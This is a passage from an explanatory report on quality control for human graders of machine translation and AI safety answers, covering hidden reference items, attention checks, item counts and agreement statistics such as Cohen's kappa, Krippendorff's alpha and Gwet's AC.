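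Ahsan, Mujadia and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals and freelancers for *Crosslingual Optimized Metric for Translation Assessment of Indian Languages*, and accepted only those who scored at least six out of ten on a reading test. The 275 graders produced about a million ratings in 13 Indian languages. Each file of 44 items contained four checks: a good translation, a bad one and a repeat of each.

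The consistency test compared each grader's scores for bad translations with their scores for the repeats. Eight graders failed, and the researchers discarded their ratings, 4.7% of the total. Another test checked whether a grader scored good and bad translations differently. The 84 graders who failed it had supplied 14.6% of the ratings. The researchers contrast these shares with the competition's crowdsourced grading, where organisers have discarded up to 60%. Screening and better pay may explain the difference, but the tests themselves may also explain it.

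The consistency test checks only whether a grader's average changed between the first showing and the repeat, so it can miss inconsistent grading. A grader who scores one bad translation 40 points higher the second time and the next one 40 points lower has an average change of zero and passes. The good-versus-bad test can fail a careful grader who has rated too few items. Most of those who failed had quit early, and only 21 of the 84 had rated more than 3,000 items.

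Ahsan and colleagues also exempted graders of Kashmiri, Sindhi and Dogri from the good-versus-bad test. Software translated into these languages so poorly that even the "good" translations were hardly better than the bad ones, so a careful grader could have failed the test. Any check that compares good items with bad ones needs a difference large enough for a competent grader to see.

### Reading a translation and hearing it

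*Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (Haq, Castilho and Graham, 2025) tested whether people grade translations differently when they hear them instead of reading them. The researchers used German-to-English translations by nine machine systems and one human from the 2022 competition, with about 450 segments from each. Mechanical Turk workers, all native English speakers, compared each translation with a written reference translation. One group read the translations, and the other heard a synthetic voice speak them. The researchers displayed the written translations as images so that workers couldn't have a browser read them aloud.

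Each job had 100 items, and about 20% of them were exact repeats or damaged copies. Only 42 of the 225 readers and 48 of the 242 listeners passed the checks, just under a fifth in each group. If all 183 readers who failed were clicking at random, about ten of the 42 who passed would also have been random clickers who passed by chance. The true number is probably smaller, because the researchers also looked for impossibly short completion times and unmoved sliders.

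The rankings below use only judgements from the workers who passed. The last column gives the competition's own ranking, which is based on about 2,100 judgements per system, compared with a few hundred in the experiment.

| Translator | Rank when read | Rank when heard | Rank in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online-W | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Online-A | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| PROMT | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Online-B | 4 | 6 | 8 |
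| Online-Y | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Online-G | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| LT22 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| JDExploreAcademy | 8 | 7 | 3 |
| Lan-Bridge | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Human | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Readers and listeners broadly agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.78. Of the 45 pairs of translation systems, 23 differed significantly when heard and 21 when read. Haq and colleagues argue that listening reveals more differences between systems, but the advantage is small. They repeated the audio experiment and describe the correlation between the two runs as weak and positive. It was slightly higher than the correlation between reading and listening. Without a second run of the reading experiment, this doesn't show that listening is more repeatable than reading.

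Neither ranking resembles the competition's. The rank correlation is −0.16 for readers and −0.20 for listeners, and the system that won the competition came ninth in both experiments. Small samples and closely matched systems probably explain much of this. But the workers had passed a demanding check, and their rankings still didn't match a larger evaluation of the same systems.

The workers also ranked the human translator last, probably because they rewarded literal translations that resembled the reference, and the human translator had phrased things more freely. Listeners in the Tamil experiment had marked down a good voice for the same reason. Workers who can spot random words in a sentence may not recognise a good translation that differs from the reference.

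### No perfect answer, and no simple way to spoil one

Unlike a copy of a recording, a chatbot's answer has no original to compare it with, and a question can have several good answers. When a user asks what to add to bleach, one good answer is to add nothing. Another suggests a separate cleaner to use on a different day, and a third asks what the user is trying to clean. An organiser could write an ideal answer and show it to the graders, but they might then mark down good answers that take another approach.

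An organiser can still hide an answer with a known grade among the ordinary ones. But that grade is known only because someone applied the rubric and others agreed, so a grader who fails the check can dispute the result, unlike a listener in a sound test who scored the hidden original at 70.

Known bad items are a problem too, because damaging a harmful answer can make it safer. If a random word replaces "bleach" in "add vinegar to bleach", a careful safety grader should rate the damaged copy as safer than the original. The score-gap test, which expects damaged copies to score worse, would count this against the grader. A small change can also make a safe answer dangerous while leaving it fluent, as when "never" is deleted from "never add vinegar to bleach".

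One sentence can therefore decide the grade, which makes skimming a much bigger problem. In most of the damaged translations that Ahsan and colleagues used, a fifth of the words had changed. A grader who reads any ten words of such a translation has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of seeing at least one changed word. Suppose instead that a chatbot's answer has 20 sentences and one of them, at a random position, is harmful. A grader who reads only the first five sentences has a 25% chance of seeing it. Sound engineers avoid this problem by using short clips. The ITU recommends about ten seconds, partly so that the content stays consistent from beginning to end.

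The grade also depends on the prompt. "Yes, two more should be fine" is harmless if the user asked about biscuits, but dangerous if they asked about painkillers after taking the maximum dose. A grader who skips the prompt to save time can get the grade wrong even after reading the whole answer. In a long conversation, the relevant message may be several turns back.

### Twelve seconds for 400 words

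An audio clip takes a fixed time to hear. Software can make sure that the clip plays to the end, as Varadhan and colleagues' platform did, but it can't make sure that a rater reads a written answer.

An organiser can work out how long an answer would take to read. At 240 words a minute, a fairly ordinary speed, a 400-word answer takes 100 seconds. If the grade arrives after 12 seconds, a grader reading at that speed had time for only the first 48 words. Finishing the answer would have meant reading at 2,000 words a minute, without looking at the prompt or stopping to think, so the grade was not based on a full reading.

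A short grading time does not always mean a bad grade. If an answer opens by telling a user to mix bleach and vinegar, a grader can flag it at once, and nothing later in the text is likely to change the verdict. To pass an answer, the grader has to read to the end to know that no sentence was harmful. Applying the same minimum time to flags and passes would penalize graders for quick, correct flags. It is better to apply the minimum only to passes, base it on the number of words, and set it low enough for fast readers to meet. At 400 words a minute, a 400-word answer takes 60 seconds to read.

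Short grading times can reveal some graders who skim, but a long time doesn't show that a grader read the answer, because they could open it, step away for two minutes and then press "safe".

Reading time also limits how much grading an organiser can reasonably ask for. Ahsan and colleagues estimated that their graders could rate 200 to 300 translations a day, but just reading 250 answers of 400 words each would take almost seven hours. ITU advises that listeners judge only one quality at a time, because answering several questions about a clip overburdens or confuses them. In a sound test, this means replaying a ten-second clip. Grading harm and honesty separately would add another 100 seconds of reading per answer, so most organisers will put both questions on one form and accept some confusion.

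### The standard comes from a policy

People with normal hearing can notice muffled sound without a rulebook, whatever country they are from. In its training, ITU introduces listeners to the kinds of damage they will hear and encourages them to explain the flaws to each other. It tells them not to discuss how they personally interpret the scale, because it wants each listener's own judgement.

A safety organiser who is applying a policy usually wants the opposite. If Ben thinks mild fumes are too minor to flag but the policy requires flagging them, his own reading of the scale is an error. Graders have to learn the policy's thresholds, and relearn them when the policy changes. An answer that was acceptable in March may break the rules in June, and every hidden item with that kind of answer will then need a new grade, whereas a sound test can keep using the same 3.5 kHz filter.

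Policies also differ from place to place. In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) drew safety rules from AI regulations in 13 jurisdictions, including 157 rules from the Chinese sources and 10 from the Turkish ones. Two graders in different jurisdictions could each apply their local rules correctly and give the same answer opposite grades.

Clear criteria help even when people are judging sound. Varadhan and colleagues gave some listeners a scoresheet for counting mispronunciations, odd pauses and other faults, with a formula for the final score. The spread of scores fell by 43% in Hindi and 53% in Tamil. Part of that drop comes from the formula, because combining many marks evens out extremes. But listeners had told the researchers they were attending to different things, and a scoresheet makes everyone attend to the same ones. A detailed safety rubric should help in the same way.

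### Answers are harder to grade than prompts

Zhao and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with their benchmark's labels. The benchmark contains prompts and answers, each labelled as breaking a given rule or not. For each of the 13 language settings, they sampled 20 items of each of four types. Ten people graded every item and could see the relevant rule as they did so.

| Type of item | Individual grades that matched the label |
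|---|---|
| Simple prompts written from a rule ("seed queries") | 88.1% |
| Prompts disguised as ordinary professional requests | 82.8% |
| Disguised prompts with text added to fool a safety filter | 82.8% |
| Answers | 72.6% |

People matched the labels 15.5 points less often on answers than on simple prompts. That comparison is not entirely fair, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately wrote the answers as borderline cases. They also made the disguised prompts difficult, so the gap of about 10 points between those and the answers is a better guide. Missing context may also have lowered the match rate on answers. The instructions told people that they would see a piece of content and a rule, but did not mention the prompt that had led to an answer.

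Taking a majority vote of the ten graders raised agreement with the labels on answers from 72.6% to 82.7%, counting ties as disagreements. If the graders had made independent mistakes at the same rate on every answer, the majority would have matched the label about 89% of the time. The shortfall means the disagreements were concentrated on particular answers, where at least half the graders rejected the label. Adding graders cannot fix those cases, and the labels themselves may be wrong. Each label required at least four of five language models to agree, so the 72.6% measures how often graders agreed with the models rather than how often they were correct.

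If 17% of the hidden originals in a sound test had the wrong label, the organiser would suspect that files had been mixed up. A similar error rate is unsurprising in the labels for borderline written answers. An organiser who used such answers as hidden test items without checking their labels would fail good graders for disagreeing with the wrong ones.

### Essay marking

Safety grading most closely resembles the marking of exam essays. Markers read long texts and apply a written mark scheme, and a question can have many good answers that look nothing alike. Senior examiners read a selection of real scripts and agree on a mark for each, because the board can't hide a perfect essay and expect everyone to give it full marks. The board then mixes these scripts in with the live ones without telling markers which are which. If a marker's scores drift too far from the agreed ones, a supervisor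 steps in, and the board may have someone else re-mark recent scripts.

This system solves several of the problems that make the sound and translation checks fail. The scripts are real, so nobody has to invent a way to spoil them. They include middling work as well as excellent and terrible work, so they can reveal a marker who is too harsh or too lenient, which attention checks cannot do. Markers have to apply the mark scheme even if they think it is foolish, as Eva does if the organiser hired her to follow a rubric.

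Safety grading is harder than essay marking in two ways. First, an essay marker may read hundreds of answers to the same question and learn the mark scheme by heart, whereas a safety grader might see questions about bleach and tax evasion and a message from a suicidal user within ten minutes. Second, essay marking can tolerate small differences. If the senior examiners agreed on 15 out of 20, a board can accept 14 or 16, so a marker who missed one paragraph may still fall within that range. A safety grader who has to choose between "safe" and "unsafe" has no such margin, so one missed sentence, or a mistake by the people who set the agreed grade, can turn a correct grade into a wrong one.

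## How are hidden reference items made, and how many are needed?

A hidden reference item is one whose correct grade the organiser already knows, mixed in with the ordinary items without a label. Examples are the exam board's agreed scripts and the answer that recommends a sleeping pill for a toddler. An organiser of safety grading has to find or write such items, choose a mix of harmful and acceptable answers, and show each grader enough of them to tell a good grader from a poor one.

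### A certain grade and an ordinary look

*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* requires that a reference item have a nearly certain correct grade and look like the other items in the batch.

The paper includes some items that fail the first requirement. In one, a user asks for the history of the bed, and both answers competently cover it from ancient platforms to adjustable mattresses. Careful graders could prefer either answer. If they split evenly, they match the organiser's answer key no more often than someone guessing at random, so the item can't distinguish careful graders from guessers.

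If an item fails the second requirement, graders can recognise it as a check. They can then read the checks closely and click through the rest, so their score on the checks is weak evidence of how well they grade the other items.

Both requirements come from a mathematical model of a company that cannot see how hard a grader works, so it estimates effort from the grader's answers to the reference items. That estimate is sound only under two assumptions. The first is that the grader puts the same effort into reference items as into everything else, which fails if the grader can recognise them. The second is that more effort makes the right answer more likely, which fails if the right answer is disputed.

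### Choosing pairs with a reward model

The researchers also automated the search for suitable items. Their method takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and scores them with a reward model, a program trained on people's past choices to predict how much people would like an answer.

1. The reward model scores both answers. Call the scores r₁ and r₂.
2. A formula turns the difference into the probability that a person would prefer the first answer: p = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁)).
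3. A second formula turns that probability into a certainty between 0 and 1: c = 2 × |p − ½|.
4. The organiser sorts the pairs by certainty and keeps as many as needed from the top.
5. Experts read the pairs that remain and throw out any with a doubtful answer.

Scores of 4 and 3.5 give a p of 0.62 and a certainty of 0.24, while scores of 4 and −2 give a p of 0.998 and a certainty of 0.995, so the second pair goes near the top of the list. The pairs come from the batch that graders are about to see, so they look like the other items in it.

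On most of the six datasets the researchers tried, the reward model's choice matched the recorded one in more than 90% of the most certain tenth of pairs. Two other reward models gave similar results. However, the test was a little easier than these results suggest. In one dataset, the recorded choices came from GPT-4 rather than people. In the safety dataset, the researchers kept only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer, so the reward model never had to choose between two dangerous ones.

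An organiser whose graders flag or pass single answers could adapt the method by having a judge model estimate how likely each answer is to be harmful and keeping those near 0% or 100%. But models can be confidently wrong. For example, a judge model that missed the chemistry in the bleach answer would rate it near 0%, and unless someone caught the mistake, the organiser would mark down graders who correctly flagged it. The experts in step 5 are there to catch such mistakes.

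### Realistic and instructed checks on Prolific

The researchers then compared their reference items with the instructed checks that surveys use. They recruited 90 people through Prolific, a website for paid online studies, and asked each of them to choose the safer answer in nine pairs from Ji and colleagues' safety dataset.

Two of the nine pairs were checks. For 45 people, these looked like any other pair. In one, a user asks how to use social media to make an ex feel bad. One answer calls the plan nasty and suggests talking to friends or a therapist, and the other recommends posting hurtful comments. The other 45 people saw the same two pairs with a sentence added to the prompt saying that this was an attention check and which answer to select. Anyone who got both checks right earned a bonus of half the base payment.

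The table gives the average accuracy on the seven pairs that were not checks.

| Type of check | People who passed both checks | People who failed at least one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Instructed | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The researchers conclude that realistic checks are better at picking out good graders. This is plausible and fits Lundmark and colleagues' survey evidence in favour of checks on content, but the experiment is too small to establish it. Each person graded only seven other pairs, so one mistake lowers a person's score by 14 points. If 15 of the 45 people in each group failed, the difference between the two gaps would have a standard error of about 6 points, which is larger than the 4.1-point difference itself. The 11-point gap is about two and a half times its own standard error, so the realistic checks probably did separate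 better graders from worse ones.

In the version that the paper prints, the instructed check on the question about the ex also contradicted the task. It told people to select the answer with the hurtful comments, although their task was to select the safer answer. Attentive people often fail contradictory checks like this.

"Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with the labels already in the dataset. To make those labels trustworthy, the researchers used only pairs on which a reward model gave the dataset's preferred answer a probability above 0.9. The experiment therefore measures how well people who pass easy checks grade other fairly easy items. Real batches also contain hard items, and *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found that a crowdsourcing platform's best workers were significantly better than its worst on harder tasks, while the two groups differed very little on easy ones.

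Requiring certainty can make reference items less useful for catching poor graders, because the most certain items tend to be the ones that poor graders also get right. An organiser can reduce this problem by choosing items whose correct grade is certain but not obvious. For example, if a 600-word answer about camping is sound except for one sentence near the end that recommends taking a lit barbecue into the tent for warmth, experts will agree that it is harmful, but a grader who stops reading halfway will pass it. An organiser cannot reliably find such items with a reward model's certainty score, so people have to look for them or write them.

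### Four kinds of answer

A reference set for harmfulness needs at least these:

- **Clear violations.** A user wants to get back at a flatmate, and the model explains how to loosen the brakes on his bicycle.
- **Clear passes.** A user asks how to descale a kettle, and the model suggests citric acid and a thorough rinse.
- **Refusals.** A user asks how to read his girlfriend's messages without her knowing, and the model declines to help.
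- **Answers that look alarming but are acceptable.** A user asks how to poison an old tree stump in his garden so that it never grows back, and the model explains where to drill the holes, which product to use and why to wear gloves.

(Reference items for honesty need a record of what the model actually did, which makes them harder to build.)

The refusals reveal which graders judge the request instead of the answer, as some of the DICES graders did. The rubric has to specify how to grade them. *IndicSafe* (2026), a benchmark of model safety in South Asian languages, labels refusals separately from safe, unsafe and ambiguous answers. It also balanced the 3,000 answers sent to human graders across kinds of harm, languages and models. A reference set should be balanced in the same way, or graders who are good at spotting violence but poor at spotting invasions of privacy will look better than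 they are.

Alarming but acceptable answers can expose a threshold that is too low. Graders B and C, from the earlier examples, have thresholds of about 0.25 and 1.65 on the scale of evidence. If the tree stump answer looks worse than a typical acceptable answer and is at 1 on that scale, B will flag it about 77% of the time and C about 26%. Similarly, the answer with the barbecue in the tent can expose a threshold that is too high. If it is at 2.5, B will flag it 99% of the time and C only 80%.

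An alarming item also shows whether a grader has read the prompt. The stump answer can be paired with a harmful version in which the user wants to poison his neighbour's oak without being caught. The model's instructions could be the same in both, so a grader who skips the prompt will get one of them wrong.

### Settling the key

Li and colleagues had three trained experts grade every answer independently, and took the majority grade as correct. The experts saw the prompt, the earlier conversation, the answer and a description of the relevant type of harm. They reviewed their disagreements only after recording their grades, so that they couldn't influence each other's initial judgments.

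A majority vote among the three experts is enough for most purposes, but an organiser choosing reference items can keep only those on which all three agreed. If each expert is right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong on 2.8% of items. The experts are wrong on only 0.14% of the items on which all three agree. This stricter rule discards 27% of the candidates, which matters little because not every candidate has to become a reference item. The real error rate will be higher than 0.14%, since experts who share a gap in their knowledge will make the same mistakes.

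Items that look alarming but are acceptable need the most care. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes a collection of prompts in up to 60 languages that pairs harmful prompts with harmless versions. To make the harmless versions, language models blanked out the words that made a prompt dangerous and filled the blanks with something innocent, such as a prop knife or a chess opening. People with professional experience in AI safety, content moderation or similar work then checked a sample of the labels.

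| Label under review | Expert agreed | Expert disagreed | Unsure or skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful (300 judgements) | 91.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Benign (300 judgements) | 65.3% | 19.0% | 15.7% |

Some experts thought a fictional or toned-down scenario was still harmful. The disagreements may come from bad items, different readings of "harmful", or both, and Neuwinger and colleagues say someone still has to adjudicate them. The experts saw only prompts, not model answers. They could also see the label they were checking, which may have nudged them to agree with it. Each language had only one or two experts. The four who covered English and German endorsed 158 of 160 labels between them, so nearly all the disputes came from other languages.

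These figures give a rough idea of how many candidates an organiser needs. Suppose the organiser wants 12 benign twins and will keep only those that all three experts approve. If the experts always object to the same items, about 65% will survive, and 18 candidates are enough. If their objections are independent, only 28% will survive, and the organiser needs about 43. For 12 harmful items, the same calculation gives 13 to 16 candidates.

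### Balancing harmful and acceptable items

A reference set of only harmless answers is easy to build but almost useless, because a grader who presses "not harmful" every time without reading will get a perfect score. Using the same mix as the real answers hardly helps, because most of those are acceptable too. This table shows how two graders who read nothing would score on 50 reference items with a pass mark of 45.

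| Reference items | Score of a grader who never flags | Score of a grader who always flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50 acceptable | 50 (passes) | 0 |
| 45 acceptable, 5 harmful | 45 (passes) | 5 |
| 25 acceptable, 25 harmful | 25 | 25 |

An even split guards against both. The organiser should also count misses and false alarms separately, because a single total would not distinguish B from C.

An uneven mix can also change how people grade. In *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation* (Le, Edmonds and colleagues, 2010), 255 people on Mechanical Turk sorted product search results into four categories. For example, a phone case returned for the search "iPhone" was "not matching". Workers first had to complete 20 practice results successfully. They then answered five questions with known answers for every 20 results, and saw an explanation whenever they got one wrong.

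The researchers ran five versions with different training questions. "Not matching" was the right answer to 8% of these questions in the first version and 84% in the last. It was the right answer for 82.67% of the actual results the workers had to sort.

Individual workers' accuracy rose from 69% to 79% as the training questions came closer to the real mix, but this is not a good reason to copy that mix, because answering "not matching" every time would have scored 82.67%. When the researchers combined several workers' answers by majority vote, the training set with the most even mix of answers gave the highest accuracy, 87.67%, compared with 85% for the set that was 84% "not matching". Le and colleagues suggest that workers who notice that one answer is very common come to expect it and miss the exceptions.

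*Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey of the field, repeats the finding that an even mix produces the most precise workers. The evidence is thinner than the survey implies, since it comes from one task, in which the even mix beat the most lopsided one by less than three points. Le and colleagues' workers also learned from explanations, which graders don't get from reference items without feedback. But safety organisers who do give feedback should expect graders to learn how often the right answer is "harmful" as well as what harm looks like.

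Balancing harmful and harmless reference items conflicts with the requirement that they look like the rest of the batch. If a batch has 900 ordinary answers, 1% of them harmful, and 100 reference items, half of them harmful, a grader will see 59 harmful answers, 50 of which are tests. Graders may work out that most harmful answers are tests, but to use this they have to read an answer closely enough to see that it is harmful, which is what the organiser wants.

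Surface differences are more dangerous, because graders can spot them without reading the answers. Current models produce few clear violations, so an organiser may have to take some from an older model that wrote shorter answers or used different headings. To test whether the reference items stand out, the organiser can hide 10 of them in a batch of 100 and ask a colleague who has never seen them to pick the 10 most likely to be reference items. Someone guessing at random would find one on average. If the colleague finds six, the organiser should rewrite the items before any grader sees them.

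### Telling 95% from 80%

Suppose a careful grader gets 95% of reference items right on average and a poor one gets 80% right. With 20 items and a pass mark of 18, the careful grader has a 92% chance of passing. This is the sum of the chances of getting exactly 20 right (35.8%), 19 right (37.7%) and 18 right (18.9%). The same calculation gives the poor grader a 21% chance of passing. The pass mark is 90% of the items in every row of this table.

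| Reference items | Pass mark | Careful graders who pass | Poor graders who pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 91% | 38% |
| 20 | 18 | 92% | 21% |
| 50 | 45 | 96% | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 99% | 0.6% |

In a team of 90 careful graders and 10 poor ones, a test with 20 items would fail about seven careful graders and eight poor ones, so almost half of the graders who failed would be careful ones. With 50 items, it would fail about three careful graders and nine or ten poor ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* likewise recommends between a few tens of items and a hundred.

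Detecting smaller differences in accuracy takes far more items. A grader who is right 90% of the time has a 62% chance of passing the test with 50 items. The organiser would need nearly 300 items to separate 90% from 95% accuracy as well as 50 items separate 80% from 95%. Splitting the set also makes each measured rate less precise, because it rests on fewer items. If a grader catches 20 of 25 harmful items, the measured hit rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 61% to 91%. An organiser who mainly cares about missed harm should therefore count only the harmful items when deciding whether the set is big enough.

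All these figures assume that the answer key is right. If two of its 50 answers are wrong, a careful grader's chance of passing falls from 96% to 79%, because the grader loses a point for almost every error in the key. An organiser who takes 50 items straight from a reward model that is right 90% of the time should expect about five wrong answers, which would lower the chance to 16%. Paying experts to check 50 items will usually help more than adding another 50 unchecked ones.

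### The square-root rule

A well-known rule of thumb gives smaller numbers. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, Liu, Steyvers and Ihler (2013) asked how many control items (reference items) to include when each worker can answer only a fixed number of questions. Adding control items gives a better estimate of how well the worker performs but leaves fewer questions for the real work.

They studied numerical estimates, such as the price of a household item. In their simplest model, each worker guesses too high or too low by a constant amount, plus some random error. The organiser measures that constant on the control items and subtracts it from the worker's other answers. If a worker answers ℓ questions and k of them are control items, the average squared error in the final estimates is proportional to

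(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

Adding control items shrinks both the top and the bottom of the fraction. The error is smallest when the number of control items, k, is close to the square root of the number of questions each worker answers, ℓ. For a worker who answers 100 questions, the best number of control items is nine. Using one or 50 instead makes the error about two thirds larger. If workers also differ in how erratic they are, the best number rises to about 15.

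The organiser needs even fewer control items if the method also uses how closely each worker agrees with the others on the real questions. For 1,000 real questions and 100 answers per worker, about three control items would be enough. But this depends on having the right statistical model. When Liu and colleagues deliberately used a wrong one, the method needed almost half of all the questions to be control items and still did worse than scoring workers on control items alone. Agreement also doesn't reveal errors that all the workers share. In Liu and colleagues' price data, all 155 students tended to guess too low, and safety graders may similarly all overlook the same kind of harm.

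*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) repeats the square-root rule as general advice, but a safety organiser should be careful with it because Liu and colleagues wanted accurate combined estimates and were not deciding whether to keep a particular worker. For someone who grades 100 answers, the rule gives about 10 reference items, and 38% of poor graders pass a test of that size. The two calculations agree at 2,500 answers, where the square root is 50 and reference items take up only 2% of the work. Organisers who use people for short jobs have to spend a larger share of the work on reference items or accept a weaker test.

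### When graders aim for the pass mark

The table of pass rates treats a grader's accuracy as fixed, but graders who know that money depends on a pass mark may adjust their effort to it. With more reference items, luck matters less, so a grader who is well above the mark can ease off until they are just above it. To keep graders working at the level it wants, the company has to set the mark just below that level, and then some good graders will fail through bad luck.

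*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* calculates how much extra items help when graders adjust their effort to the pass mark. If effort were fixed, the chance that a good grader fails would shrink exponentially as the number of items, n, grew. When graders adjust their effort, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n). A 10% chance with 25 items would fall to about 0.01% with 100 items in the first case, but only to about 4% in the second. These percentages are only illustrations, because the result holds for large n and ignores constants. Still, an organiser who wants 95% accuracy should not announce a pass mark of 80% and rely on a long test to make up the difference.

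### Replacing items

Reference items become less useful with reuse, because graders who repeatedly see the same odd question will remember it, and some will tell their colleagues. According to *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers can identify such questions collectively and pay more attention to them, which makes the questions useless as checks. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* warns that small pools cause this problem, because the questions repeat and workers flag them. To avoid this, Le and colleagues used training questions that had never appeared on any crowdsourcing platform. They also reversed the usual mix of answers, because about 80% of results in earlier runs of the task had been "matching", and returning workers might have expected that again.

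Hidden items stay useful for longer when they are drawn from a larger pool. If every grader sees the same 50 items, one grader's notes can reveal all of them to the whole team. If the organiser draws 50 at random for each grader from a pool of 500, any two graders will have only about five in common. But if three experts each spend three minutes on every item, a pool of 500 takes 75 hours of expert time. Giving graders feedback shortens an item's useful life, because explaining a mistake tells the grader that the item was a test.

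Some crowdsourcing organisers save money by altering old items to make new ones. For example, a tree stump in an old item could become a wasps' nest, with the answer changed to match. In safety grading, experts have to check every altered item before it is used.

The organiser can find out when items need replacing by mixing in new ones of similar difficulty and comparing graders' scores on the two sets. If graders get 97% of the old items right and 86% of the new ones, they have probably learned the old ones, and the 86% is the better guide to how accurately they grade everything else.

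## How can graders be checked when no item has an agreed answer?

Hidden reference items need an agreed correct grade, which many answers lack. Experts may disagree about a borderline answer, or a new policy may not have any worked examples yet. An organiser can still compare a grader's work with other graders' work, an expert's, or the same grader's earlier grades. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) summarises Klaus Krippendorff's categories. He calls agreement between people reproducibility, agreement with oneself stability, and agreement with a known standard accuracy, which hidden reference items measure.

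### Agreement beyond chance

Percentage agreement is the share of items on which two graders give the same grade. It can be very misleading when one grade is much more common than the other. Suppose two graders read the same 1,000 answers and each flags 20, with only 10 flagged by both. Their percentage agreement is 98%, even though each grader did not flag half of the answers the other flagged.

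| | Second grader flags | Second grader passes |
|---|---|---|
| First grader flags | 10 | 10 |
| First grader passes | 10 | 970 |

The two graders agree on 980 of the 1,000 answers, or 98%. But two people who each flagged 20 answers at random would agree on about 96%, because they would both pass nearly every answer.

In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction for this, now called Cohen's kappa:

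κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader flags answers. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. In the example, pₑ is (0.02 × 0.02) + (0.98 × 0.98) = 0.9608, so kappa is 0.0192 / 0.0392, or 0.49. If each grader had flagged 500 answers and they had still agreed on 98%, pₑ would be 0.5 and kappa would be 0.96.

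*Tackling Hate Speech in Low-resource Languages with Context Experts* (2023) gives an extreme case. If only one post in 100 is hateful, and one person flags it while the other flags nothing, they agree on 99% of the posts but their kappa is zero.

The low kappa in the example of the 1,000 answers reflects a real problem. When either grader flags an answer, the other flags it only half the time, and anyone counting harmful answers needs those flags to be right. Some researchers treat such results as a defect of the statistic. Spiliopoulou and colleagues, for example, attribute their graders' low chance-corrected agreement to heavily skewed ratings, which do lower the figure. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of people judged whether 90 model answers broke particular rules. They agreed on only 88.9%, yet their kappa was 0.76. Those two figures imply a chance agreement of about 54%, so violations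 must have been common.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if all the grades were randomly shuffled. For the 1,000 answers, alpha is also 0.49. Its advantage is that it works with any number of graders, with missing grades, and with scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) used alpha because people rated pairs of answers on a five-point scale and nobody rated every pair.

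Both statistics fall when graders have different thresholds. *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations* (2017) explains that alpha comes from a field in which graders are meant to be interchangeable, so it makes no allowance for personal leanings. Graders B and C from the earlier examples discriminate equally well, but if their mistakes are independent, they will agree on only 59% of the 200 answers, a kappa of 0.27. An organiser therefore can't tell from a low kappa whether graders need better judgement or just a common threshold.

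For numerical ratings, such as severity from 1 to 5, researchers often use the intraclass correlation:

ICC = item variance / (item variance + grader variance + error variance)

Item variance comes from real differences between answers, grader variance from some graders being harsher than others, and error variance from everything else. Suppose one grader rates four answers 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a more lenient one rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The ICC is 0.77 if it includes grader variance and 1 if it leaves it out, because the two graders differ by exactly one point on every answer. If a report quotes an ICC without naming the version, readers can't tell which one was used.

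The ICC also falls when the answers are alike. If grader and error variance add up to 0.5, an item variance of 1.5 gives an ICC of 0.75. If a newer model's answers are nearly all mild and the item variance is only 0.1, the same graders get an ICC of 0.17.

People who agree poorly as individuals can still produce a reliable average. In *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, one group judged whether tweets about refugees fitted Twitter's definition of hate speech, and another group gave their own opinion. Agreement between individuals was low, with alphas of only 0.18 to 0.29, but the share of people who said yes to each tweet correlated at 0.895 between the two groups.

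### Agreement depends on the model being graded

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its second family of language models, measures how closely safety graders agreed with each other. Three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and the majority decided whether it broke the safety rules. Agreement, corrected for chance, ranged from 0.70 to 0.95 across batches and averaged 0.92 on answers from Meta's own chat model. It was lower for models that broke the rules more often, such as Vicuna.

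Kappa, by contrast, often falls as violations become rare. Meta used a different statistic, Gwet's AC, which has the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. According to *Clarify User Expertise* (2026), it assumes that graders usually know what grade to give and guess only occasionally. With two possible grades, its estimate of chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of answers flagged. For the two graders who share 10 flags, that is 0.04 instead of kappa's 0.96, so Gwet's AC is 0.98 while kappa is 0.49.

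Arithmetic alone can produce the pattern Meta saw. Suppose two graders each catch 80% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 2% of acceptable ones, independently of each other.

| Harmful answers in the batch | Percentage agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| 2% | 96% | 0.35 | 0.95 |

The graders are equally good in both rows. A developer whose new model is safer could report that grading had improved or worsened, depending on the statistic. Meta's raters may also have found Vicuna's answers harder to judge, and the published figures don't separate the two explanations. An organiser comparing graders should give them the same items, and publish the number of flags and how many overlap.

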